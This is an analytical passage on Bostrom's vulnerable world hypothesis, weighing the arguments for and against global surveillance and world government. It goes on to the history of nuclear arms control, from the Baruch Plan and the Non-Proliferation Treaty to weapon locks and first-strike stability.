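Policing deals with individuals and small groups inside a country, while global governance deals with states. If a state could safely strike first, watching its citizens would do little to prevent an attack, because the government itself has the reason to attack. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could even increase this danger, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' power to tax, conscript and persuade. But it might also make arms treaties easier to verify.

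A global authority would make the first-strike problem simple to solve in principle. It could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and give inspectors whatever access they needed, or it could keep its own arsenal in case somebody cheated. In the scenario with much worse global warming, it could compel every state to cut emissions. Surveillance adds little there, because penalties after the fact are enough. Bostrom mentions one exception among the dangers that come from many people's ordinary incentives. An invention that made it much easier for criminal organizations to expand might create a threat that only unprecedented surveillance could contain.

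The single-release pathogen requires both remedies. Every state would have to monitor its people or find an equally reliable safeguard, and some states would refuse, perhaps because their constitutions protect privacy. Bostrom compares such a state, even one that works well in other respects, to a failed state that shelters pirates, and says other countries would have grounds for complaint. Only a strong global authority could reliably make the state comply.

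As far as the hypothesis is concerned, Bostrom says, this authority could be a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone in an emergency, and it need not resemble the United Nations. He adds that the hypothesis doesn't strictly require the means to be fully legitimate.

### Waiting for the alarm

Bostrom doubts that states could wait until a black ball is in sight before adopting such drastic remedies. During the Cold War, it was widely accepted that nuclear war was a real possibility, and getting rid of most of the weapons would also have saved more than $10 trillion. Yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A worse danger might create more political will, but it might also give states stronger reasons to cheat on an agreement or stay out of it.

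Agreements are slow even when the stakes are clear. Governments have to explain why they want one, answer objections, negotiate terms and build institutions, and by the time one holdout is ready to join, another country may have changed its mind. A warning might come too late for this. Bostrom imagines a top laboratory publishing a paper one week and a blogger explaining the next how anybody could use it for mass destruction. Control might then have to begin within hours or days, but a reliable Panopticon would take many years to build. In some cases there would be no usable warning, because people could plausibly deny the danger or because explaining it would spread the instructions.

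The historical evidence is more mixed than this suggests, as Bostrom acknowledges in a note that cites the agreement to protect the ozone layer as a success. But his argument about surveillance doesn't depend much on history. If a warning comes only days ahead and a surveillance system takes years to build, someone has to start building it before the warning comes.

One compromise would be to build the surveillance system but leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom accepts that this has drawbacks, and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned in 2013 that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the hands of panicked or malicious officials.

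If nobody builds a surveillance system in advance, governments might improvise something cruder. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting an attack. That could mean imprisoning around a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, or 800,000 if there were 8,000 plotters. Milder versions would keep suspects away from the necessary equipment, or make only people on a watch list wear tags.

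### What Bostrom concludes

Although he describes a Panopticon, Bostrom concludes only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives people a reason to favor stronger surveillance and global governance. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He doesn't say whether it outweighs the reasons against, which he discusses very little because he considers them already well known.

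The argument for universal surveillance and world government supports only the police power to suppress acts that almost everybody strongly opposes and the global power to settle disputes that could end in devastation, such as arms races in weapons of mass destruction. It does not justify installing cameras to catch tax evaders.

Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biology, these include tracking key materials and equipment, monitoring scientists in laboratories, checking the backgrounds of staff and customers, and protecting whistleblowers. Funders and ethics committees could ask whether research would help bioterrorists years later, as well as whether it endangers laboratory workers. But he warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may work only for a while.

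### Living under surveillance

Hardly anyone wants to destroy civilization, which seems like a good reason not to monitor everyone. Most terrorists want something else, such as territory, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want catastrophe for its own sake are rarer and probably less capable. Nobody has yet caused harm close to Bostrom's threshold, so perhaps catastrophe is harder to cause than it seems, or existing safeguards work better than people think.

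This objection is weaker against Type-1 vulnerabilities than against terrorism in general. An attack that exploits one by definition no longer takes much skill, so attackers' past incompetence is weak evidence about the risk. Even if there were 80 attackers instead of 8,000, about half the risk would remain on Bostrom's assumptions. But the number matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. A system that stops 99.9% of attackers leaves an 8% chance of disaster if there are 80 of them, but is almost useless if there are 8,000. If the number is small, controls on a key material or on who can work in a laboratory might also reduce the risk a good deal, with far fewer drawbacks.

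Even if the system were global, democratic, effective and run by good people, it would still affect how people think. New and unpopular ideas often begin in private, and people who believe that everything is recorded may stick to safe opinions. Bostrom grants this, but he also suggests that surveillance could make people more trusting, because fewer would get away with crime. That might be true of dealings between strangers, but people value trust between friends partly because it doesn't depend on being able to check.

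Blurring and anonymity help only partly, because people censor themselves in response to what they think the watchers can see. Keeping the surveillance secret would not solve this for long, because people would probably find out. Until they did, nobody could consent to the system or hold its operators accountable.

Bostrom's case that the Panopticon is affordable is also in tension with his main argument, which supports surveillance only against acts that almost everyone strongly opposes. He says that at $140 a head it would plausibly save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on courts and prisons. Those savings come from using it against a wider range of acts than his main argument supports. Once the cameras exist, watching for one more offense costs very little, and governments disagree about what should count as an offense; some would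 include peaceful protest.

The system could also become a single point of failure. Governments that trusted it might spend less on vaccines, shelters and other defenses that would matter when it missed something. People with bad intentions would have good reason to seek jobs inside it or learn to fool the classifier. The panel of 100 citizens is a sensible safeguard against corrupt officers because nobody can choose who sits on it, but it does nothing about footage that the software never flags. Governments could avoid some of these problems by keeping their other defenses, though it is hard to keep funding preparations for an emergency that officials say they have prevented.

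### The state as the source of danger

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that a world surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. Governments caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. By Tabarrok's figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's. A world government would have to stay in power to do its job, so its rulers would have reasons to crush dissent, find scapegoats and suppress any technology that might create rivals. They would also want the most dangerous technologies for themselves. In Bostrom's own sketches, they have a nuclear arsenal and an AI system that watches every person on Earth.

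Tabarrok also thinks Bostrom confuses being able to solve a problem with wanting to. Governments can already tax pollution within their borders, but many subsidize fossil fuels instead, because a few firms gain a lot while everyone else loses a little. A world government could spread the cost of each subsidy over billions more people.

The Mongol example can also support world government, which is supposed to prevent wars of conquest. Cambodia is better evidence against it, because Vietnam's army removed the Khmer Rouge in 1979, and a world state's citizens would have no foreign army to do the same for them. Bostrom accepts this point too, saying that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good, because the regime might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way.

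A commenter on the essay objected that Tabarrok overstates Bostrom's recommendations, and that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a pathogen could kill billions after one malicious act. The commenter reads that passage fairly, but in the list of policy implications at the start of his paper, Bostrom says that a general capacity to deal with Type-1 inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

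The disagreement is largely about the relative probabilities of devastation and permanent tyranny. Suppose that the two are equally bad, that there is a 10% chance of a black ball that partial measures would miss, and that the Panopticon would stop half of those. The Panopticon would then cut the risk of devastation by five percentage points, so it would be worth building only if it raised the risk of permanent tyranny by less than that. Nobody knows either effect well. There are many historical examples of governments abusing surveillance and none of a black ball, but the lack of black balls is weaker evidence than it seems because few people would survive one to record it.

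Tabarrok would rather rely on rapid and varied progress. He assumes that every black ball has an antidote, such as a cheap vaccine for an engineered pathogen, and argues that if people draw many balls at once, the antidote is more likely to come out before the danger or along with it. He is right, but the effect is small in a large urn. With 100 balls, one of them black and one its antidote, the black ball comes out first half the time if people draw one at a time and about 45% of the time if they draw ten at a time. With 10,000 balls, drawing ten at a time only reduces the figure to 49.95%. Speed helps more, because if a danger adds some risk every year, halving the wait for the antidote halves the total risk. But speed doesn't help against a weapon that somebody uses in the first week, and Bostrom allows that some dangers may have no antidote even at the highest level of technology.

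The economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the danger is growing. In a blog post on Bostrom's paper, he wrote that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage, but that he had not seen a data series showing this for guns, poison, germs, hacking or anything else. He added a comment by Anders Sandberg, who had looked at an index of weapons' lethality and found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do. Nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as AK-47 rifles. This is useful evidence against a gradual increase in vulnerability, but less useful against a sudden one, because a chart of lethality would also look flat until somebody discovered easy nukes.

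Hanson also objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of strong governance but leaves the downsides to the existing literature. A world government with futuristic technology could have new downsides too, and somebody should look for those. Lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law, and Hanson worries that policy based on unlikely disasters goes wrong in the same way. There are extreme scenarios on both sides, and they are hard to weigh against each other. His priority is to improve governance so that people can have more of its benefits with fewer downsides. That seems right, but a reform that takes fifty years doesn't address Bostrom's point about timing.

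### Repression and the apocalyptic residual

Surveillance might also create the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, the people who want the world to end. Each increase in surveillance could therefore produce more of these people, and then a case for still more surveillance. Ćirković names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labor brigade, and years later she invites an alien civilization to invade Earth.

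The evidence for the size of this effect is thin. It consists of a novel and some general scholarship on the nihilism of totalitarian movements, and even in the novel, the other leading conspirator is an American billionaire whom radical environmentalism has turned against humanity. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it would matter most where surveillance stops few attacks. If surveillance stops 20% of attacks, a 25% increase in the remaining attacks cancels the benefit. If it stops 99%, the remaining attacks would have to increase a hundredfold. The vicious circle is therefore mainly a problem for clumsy or incomplete surveillance, which is what governments would have for many years while building a Panopticon.

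Ćirković does not accuse Bostrom of promoting totalitarianism, and accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary in a sufficiently unlucky world. He would first try two milder courses. One is to weaken totalitarian movements and deradicalize people who might join the apocalyptic residual. Under Bostrom's assumptions about uncertainty, this would reduce the risk only slightly, but it is worth doing for other reasons.

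The other is to map technology. Real technologies build on one another, so inventing them is less random than drawing balls from Bostrom's urn. Ćirković compares the task to that of a good mechanic, who knows roughly which groups of a car's thousands of parts do what and which tend to fail. Researchers could use patent analysis, expert surveys and simulations to map possible technologies, then mark the dangerous regions and avoid them.

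Such a map would make differential technological development much easier, but a good one would also help anyone who wanted to find a black ball. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by producing hazardous information, so the mapmakers would need rules about who could see which parts. Laboratories and states would still have to agree to stay out of the marked regions.

### Who speaks for humanity

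Hobson and Corry (2023), writing from international relations, ask who would decide what humanity needs protection from. Their paper, *Existential security*, replies to a paper of the same name by Sears (2020), which argued that governments should treat man-made threats to human survival as a security matter, with humankind rather than the nation as the thing to protect. Hobson and Corry worry that calling something a security matter has usually allowed leaders to take exceptional measures and suspend ordinary politics. Whoever acts in the name of humanity gains that power over everyone, and in practice this could be a global security elite working within existing hierarchies.

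They also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is fairly direct, such as an army on the border, and emergency measures against it can end when it does. A risk is only a condition that makes future harm possible. Such conditions exist everywhere and never entirely go away, so measures against them can spread without limit. The Panopticon fits this description closely, since it watches everyone on the grounds that anyone might someday cause harm.

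Bostrom's remark about states that refuse to monitor their citizens matters because some government or council would have to decide which countries were delinquent, and the most powerful states would be the least likely to be named. Ćirković replies that Hobson and Corry misread Bostrom, whose measures become more intrusive only in proportion to the danger. That answers the charge that Bostrom wants a police state however small the danger, but someone would still have to judge how great the danger is.

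Sears has a better reply, which is that the national security frame could make threats to humanity worse. Existing hierarchies already control the most dangerous weapons and use them to protect particular nations. Hobson and Corry accept this mismatch between protecting nations and protecting humanity. Their argument supports giving weaker countries a real say in any global scheme more than it supports having no scheme.

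### Could surveillance be safe?

Defenders of surveillance have mostly answered these objections by proposing redesigns. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Parts of this already exist. Police who wanted to know which phones were near several crime scenes used to need the full list from each place, but cryptographers have developed a way to find the numbers that appear on every list without revealing the rest.

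Requiring several permissions makes it more likely that the system will be blocked when it is needed. Suppose five bodies must all give permission, and each independently has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt and a 5% chance of wrongly refusing in an emergency. The chance that all five are corrupt is one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one wrongly blocks the system is about 23%. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because any one body can prevent action rather than take it. The one in 100,000 figure is also too low, because a dictator who captured one body would probably go after the other four.

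Nielsen asks the more ambitious question of whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and real-world safeguards elsewhere. He is encouraged that surveillance systems have had so little outside oversight, competition or division of work among people with different motives, because this leaves many obvious improvements to try. He also observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the median citizen, yet seems to do people much less harm.

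The comparison with Apple may not carry over. Unlike Apple, a global monitoring system would have police powers and no competitors, and the courts able to punish it might belong to the same government. Nielsen himself says people should be extremely hesitant to accept such a regime, and he suspects there are other solutions. He has posed a research problem but has not yet offered a design.

Bostrom's last reply is that a careful project could reduce the risk of tyranny even if it carried some risk of its own. If well-meaning people build a system with safeguards in calm times, a frightened government may not build a worse one in a crisis. Suppose the careful system has a 5% chance of leading to tyranny and the crisis system a 50% chance. Building the careful system then reduces the risk only if, without it, there is more than a 10% chance that a crisis would lead to the worse one. Its safeguards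 would also have to last. Bostrom notes that people might subvert the system, that flaws might appear only after years of normal use, and that other countries might copy the cameras without the safeguards. A government in a crisis might also take over the careful system and remove its restrictions.

### Will a world system emerge anyway?

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that a world system of governance is likely to emerge if humanity survives long enough. If so, the practical question is what kind. They define such a system by its effects: it makes war between states much less likely, has recognized authority to settle disputes, and makes international cooperation much easier. A centralized world state would qualify, and so would a voluntary union so closely integrated that war between its members was practically impossible, as in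 the European Union.

They find routes to such a system in three schools of thought about international relations:

- Realists think states mainly seek security. Some of them concluded after 1945 that nuclear weapons had made it impossible for states to protect their people separately. Daniel Deudney, for example, expects security to come from a federal arrangement in which several authorities must agree before anyone can use the weapons, with no single center that could seize them all.
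- Constructivists emphasize ideas and identities. Alexander Wendt argues that people and nations struggle for recognition as equals, sometimes at the cost of their own safety, and that only a world state could guarantee it. His guess is that this will take about 200 years.
- Liberals point to trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy, which they expect to reinforce one another. World trade rose from about 25% of GDP in 1972 to about 63% in 2022.

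Jebari and Adler use this to defend the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is unusually high now but will fall very low within a few centuries. Ending rivalry between great powers would reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, biological weapons and reckless races to develop new technology. It would also free some of the world's military spending, which was $2.4 trillion in 2023, more than twice the cost of the Panopticon.

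The philosopher David Thorstad is more skeptical of world government. He argues that it would have at most about 20 times the incentive of the United States to protect humanity, because about 4% of humanity already lives in the United States. Jebari and Adler reply that most of the benefit would come from removing the causes of wars and arms races, whatever the government cared about. Their reply seems right, at least for dangers that states create.

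Their forecast is harder to accept. John Mearsheimer, another realist, argues that states will not submit to institutions they regard as tools of their rivals, and that oceans make it too hard for one power to dominate the world. Jebari and Adler answer the point about oceans by citing drones, satellites and nuclear-powered fleets, but leave the point about institutions for liberal scholars to answer. Some people in each of the three schools expect a world system, but this is weak evidence for the forecast, since others in each school don't expect one and the three predictions rest on incompatible accounts of what drives states.

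Even if Wendt's forecast of a world state is correct, disaster might come first. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If that rate continued for the 200 years Wendt suggests, the chance of disaster before the world state arrived would be about 31%. Jebari and Adler consider terrorist attacks unlikely to threaten extinction, so their argument supports the world government in Bostrom's remedy but gives almost no support to the universal surveillance.

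### Objections that also apply to modest agreements

World government is one of three conditions that, according to Assadi in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, could each in principle stop competition from pushing the world into a future almost nobody would have chosen. The other two are strong coordination among separate states and a strong advantage for defense. These correspond roughly to coordination and hardening, and the case against the Panopticon affects them unevenly.

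The fear of permanent tyranny applies almost entirely to ambitious interventions. A country can leave a treaty on laboratory safety, and people elsewhere can see what happens without it. Ćirković's vicious circle also starts only with real repression, and background checks at laboratories are unlikely to turn many people against civilization. Monitoring does discourage unconventional work where it is used, but laboratory monitoring applies to a few thousand scientists who chose to handle dangerous pathogens, while universal surveillance would force eight billion people to wear a monitoring device around their necks.

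Hobson and Corry's question about who decides applies at every scale. If a few rich countries write the rules for biotechnology, poorer ones may lose access to useful tools without having had a say. Modest schemes can be captured too, since established firms can use licensing requirements to keep out competitors. Bostrom's doubts about timing also apply to small treaties, which take years to negotiate.

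One of Tabarrok's objections applies more to voluntary agreements than to a world government. If governments ban a cheaper way to enrich uranium, companies that want it for power stations will obey but a country that wants bombs may not, so the ban could slow the peaceful use more than the dangerous one. A world government could force everyone to comply, whereas the parties to a voluntary agreement have to detect a country that cheats and give it some reason to stop. Tabarrok nevertheless thinks that agreement and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that more international policing of the riskiest technologies could do some good without a world government.

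## Nuclear weapons: the Baruch Plan and what followed

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority was running every dangerous part of the nuclear industry. For a single technology, the plan was almost as ambitious as the world government Bostrom describes. The Soviet Union rejected it, and by 1986 the two countries together had about 70,000 warheads. Governments have since relied on narrower agreements and on engineering, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

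### An authority that would own the uranium

The American proposal began with five consultants to the State Department, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the official who oversaw it and the consultants' chairman. The consultants first looked for an inspection system that could back up a ban on atomic weapons, but they concluded unanimously that none would work as long as countries ran their own nuclear plants.

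One reason, a technical one, was that making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector often cannot tell from a plant what its owner intends. The other reasons had more to do with people. Watching a single uranium enrichment plant would take about 300 inspectors, who would have to check individuals as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want a career looking for evidence of bad faith, and inspectors who did no research of their own would not recognize a plant that used a new method. A country that expected others to cheat would also have a strong reason to start a secret program of its own.

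The consultants proposed controlling nuclear material from the mine onward. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and they pointed out that control would be vastly harder if clay or iron could do the same, which is roughly the situation in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, operate all the plants that made bomb material, and do its own weapons research so that it would know as much as any country that cheated. Countries could still run power stations and ordinary research reactors under license.

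This would make inspection much easier. Only the Authority would be allowed to enrich uranium, so any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed. A country could still seize the plants on its territory, but other countries would have some warning.

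### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of June 14, 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He estimated that a country could have a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and thought this left no time for debate.

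Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention banning nuclear weapons. According to *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, he wanted to consider enforcement only after the ban was in place, and he refused to give up the veto. He also thought the Americans overemphasized inspection. In July he told a private meeting that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

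| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who runs dangerous plants** | The Authority | The Authority, with mining and refining left to private firms | National governments |
| **When the US gives up its bombs** | At a late stage, with no date | Once controls and penalties are working | Within three months |
| **What happens to violators** | Other countries have time to respond | Set penalties that nobody can veto | National penalties, and Security Council action subject to veto |

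The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. According to documents from Stalin's papers described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December, the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it needed the Security Council's approval and a Soviet veto was certain.

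### Did either side want a deal?

The veto was probably the least important issue, though it got most of the attention. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the voting rules were. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant and suggest that Baruch could no longer compromise on it because he had stressed it so much in public.

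The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. The plan began with a survey of uranium, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States went on making bombs. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards in the negotiations, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. He said Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

As a made-up example, suppose the Soviet Union would gain 10 if international control were completed, but lose 5 if it revealed its mines and plants and the process then broke down. It should join only if completion is more than one-third likely. If there are four stages, each 75% likely to succeed, the chance of completing all of them is about 32%, which is just too low. A government that sincerely wanted international control could therefore have refused.

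The Soviet Union could also have feared that inspectors would help an enemy choose targets. Several American generals favored attacking it before it had a bomb. Bertrand Russell, who had warned the House of Lords about scientific self-destruction in 1945, agreed with them for a time and wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without the Soviet leadership seeing it as a threat to its existence.

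Most of the historians Zaidi and Dafoe cite doubt that Stalin was a reasonable actor, although the evidence above fits an account of two reasonable actors in an impossible position. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin launched a crash program to build a bomb. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko find that he was fully committed to it, and he seems not to have been very afraid of either the bomb or an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." The second remark makes the first harder to interpret, because a leader who was willing to disarm if others did, but was sure they wouldn't, would also have kept his bomb.

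American policymakers were not obviously more reasonable. Many of them wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe, and they expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the good uranium and the industry to catch up quickly. The historian Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda, but histories by Gregg Herken and Barton Bernstein suggest that the consultants behind the original report sincerely believed it could work.

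Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had several sufficient causes. This seems right. Baruch's terms made a Soviet refusal nearly certain, but gentler terms would probably have failed too, because neither government wanted to be without the bomb while the other had a powerful army and uncertain intentions. The least certain part is how Stalin would have responded to a better offer. He made nearly all the decisions himself, and Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

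The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of warheads in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments then tried a system much closer to the one the consultants had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects plants that countries continue to own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, made those inspections compulsory for most of the world. As their side of the treaty's bargain, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

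IAEA inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements, much as auditors would, and rely on cameras and seals between visits. They aim to notice if a country diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, either of which is roughly enough for a first bomb. If the material is ready to use in a weapon, they try to notice within a month.

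The consultants' warnings proved partly right. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons program, partly at a site they had visited regularly. They had missed it because they checked only what Iraq declared. The IAEA responded with a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. Countries can choose whether to sign it.

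Inspectors did much better in North Korea, but it made less difference. In 1992 their samples showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. Baruch's worry about the veto seems more justified here than it did in 1946, because a veto can protect a smaller country from penalties short of war, even though it cannot stop great powers from going to war with each other.

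The Soviet fear that inspections would help an attacker has also proved reasonable. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in 2025. The IAEA had been inspecting all of these sites. The attackers had other sources of intelligence, so inspections may have added little. But a government deciding how much to disclose will notice that inspected sites were bombed.

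### Why there are nine nuclear states and not twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There were four at the time, and there are nine today: the five recognized under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Bostrom attributes the smaller than feared number partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation.

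Kennedy's figures were a warning about what might happen if diplomacy failed, so they are a poor baseline for measuring how much diplomacy achieved. The membership record is also weak evidence that the treaty worked. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left before its first test, so no country has carried out its first test while a member. But governments that wanted a bomb had good reason to stay out, so the record would look much the same even if the treaty had changed nobody's mind.

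The scarcity of bomb material explains why no terrorist group has made a nuclear weapon, but it explains much less about why some rich countries haven't. Japan has more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, enough for about a thousand bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each, and has chosen not to make any. Cost also explains little about which countries have built bombs. North Korea and Pakistan built them even though a bomb program is very expensive for a poor country, while Canada and West Germany could easily have afforded one but built no bombs.

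Alliances probably explain more than the treaty does. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all had American protection, which gave them a reason to listen when Washington objected. South Korea began a weapons program in the early 1970s and dropped it after the United States threatened the relationship. Treaty membership alone was clearly not enough to stop Taiwan, which ratified in 1970 but carried on secret weapons work until American pressure ended it in 1988. Alliances don't explain everything either, since Britain and France built bombs despite being American allies, and Sweden gave up its program in the 1960s without having a formal ally.

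The treaty's main contribution was probably to let countries see each other's restraint. Many countries were in something like an assurance game with their neighbors, in which each preferred to go without the bomb if the others did. Argentina and Brazil, for example, each had a nuclear program that worried the other. In 1991, several years before either joined the treaty, they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities. A worldwide treaty provides similar assurance to countries that would never have negotiated so many separate deals. It also lets an ally that objects to a country's weapons program point to that country's promise not to build the bomb.

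So the treaty seems to have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, though alliances may have mattered more for the rich countries that could most easily have built bombs. Nobody can separate the two effects precisely, partly because the treaty and the alliances worked together. The treaty might become less effective if these countries stopped trusting American protection, since they would have the least difficulty building a bomb.

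The weak point of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the nuclear powers' promise to work toward disarmament, which has no deadline and no penalty for breaking it. The treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document.

Test bans have had similarly mixed results. The treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. A complete ban has been open for signature since 1996 but cannot come into force until 44 named countries have all ratified it, and several have refused. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because a single country can block the treaty for all the others. Even so, from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon, so the unratified treaty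 may have strengthened a norm that most of the nuclear powers were willing to follow anyway.

### Locks on the weapons

Agreements between governments do little about a stolen bomb or a rogue officer. In 1960, members of Congress visiting allied bases in Europe were alarmed at how lightly American troops guarded the nuclear weapons there, and in 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for them. These locks, called **permissive action links**, are built into a weapon and prevent it from detonating unless someone enters a code, which the crew receives only with an authorized order. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong codes.

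The locks are a very pure form of hardening, because they work against a thief, a terrorist or an ally's army without requiring anyone's agreement. Rivals also want each other to have them. American officials talked openly about the locks in the early 1960s, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy them.

A lock still protects a weapon only if people use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. The Navy did not put such locks on its submarine missiles during the Cold War, because it wanted crews to be able to retaliate if an attack had destroyed their headquarters. Locks also cannot prevent a launch ordered by a president who has the codes and wrongly believes that an attack is under way.

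### Making a first strike pointless

A country can reduce that last danger by making sure it doesn't need to decide quickly. **Second-strike capability** means being able to retaliate after absorbing an enemy's attack. When both sides have it, neither gains much by striking first, and a leader who gets a doubtful radar warning can wait. Bostrom notes that American war plans put much more emphasis on attacking first in a crisis until both superpowers had reasonably secure second-strike forces, around the mid-1960s. In his "safe first strike" scenario, such forces are impossible.

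Some ways of protecting a retaliatory force are themselves dangerous. For a while the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock, which was very expensive and increased the risk of accidents. Both countries also put missiles in underground silos of reinforced concrete. Enough silos can threaten the other side while protecting the side that built them, even though a silo looks purely defensive.

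Suppose country A has 1,000 missiles in silos and country B has 200. Each missile carries one warhead, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If B attacks with everything, it destroys about 160 missiles, leaving A with 840 to retaliate. A's larger arsenal makes it very secure, but it also lets A aim three warheads at each of B's silos. The chance that a silo survives all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so B would be left with one or two missiles while A still had 400 in reserve. B now has to build hundreds more missiles or be ready to launch at the first sign of an attack, even if A built its arsenal only to be safe.

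The threat to B comes from A's missiles, not the concrete around them. A needs many missiles because it expects to lose some, and it can use any it doesn't lose to attack. If A instead put 50 missiles on submarines that nobody could find, nearly all would survive, but they could destroy only about 40 of B's 200 silos. Both countries could then retaliate, and neither would have much reason to rush. Early submarine missiles were also too inaccurate to be much use against silos, although later ones are accurate enough. The Soviet Union achieved something similar on land in 1985, when it deployed missiles on trucks that could keep moving.

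Putting several warheads on each silo-based missile increases the advantage of striking first. If each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys about 800 and has none left, while the other side has 200. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at every silo using only 667 missiles. It destroys about 960 and keeps 333 of its own. For this reason, American and Russian negotiators agreed in 1993 to ban multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but the treaty never came into force.

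Missile defenses can cause the same trouble. A defense that could not stop a full attack might stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, so it is most useful to the side that strikes first. The superpowers accepted this logic in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting their defenses, but the United States withdrew in 2002. Differential technological development is therefore harder than it sounds, because whether a technology is protective can depend on who has it and what other technologies they have.

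### Cutting the arsenals, and the end of New START

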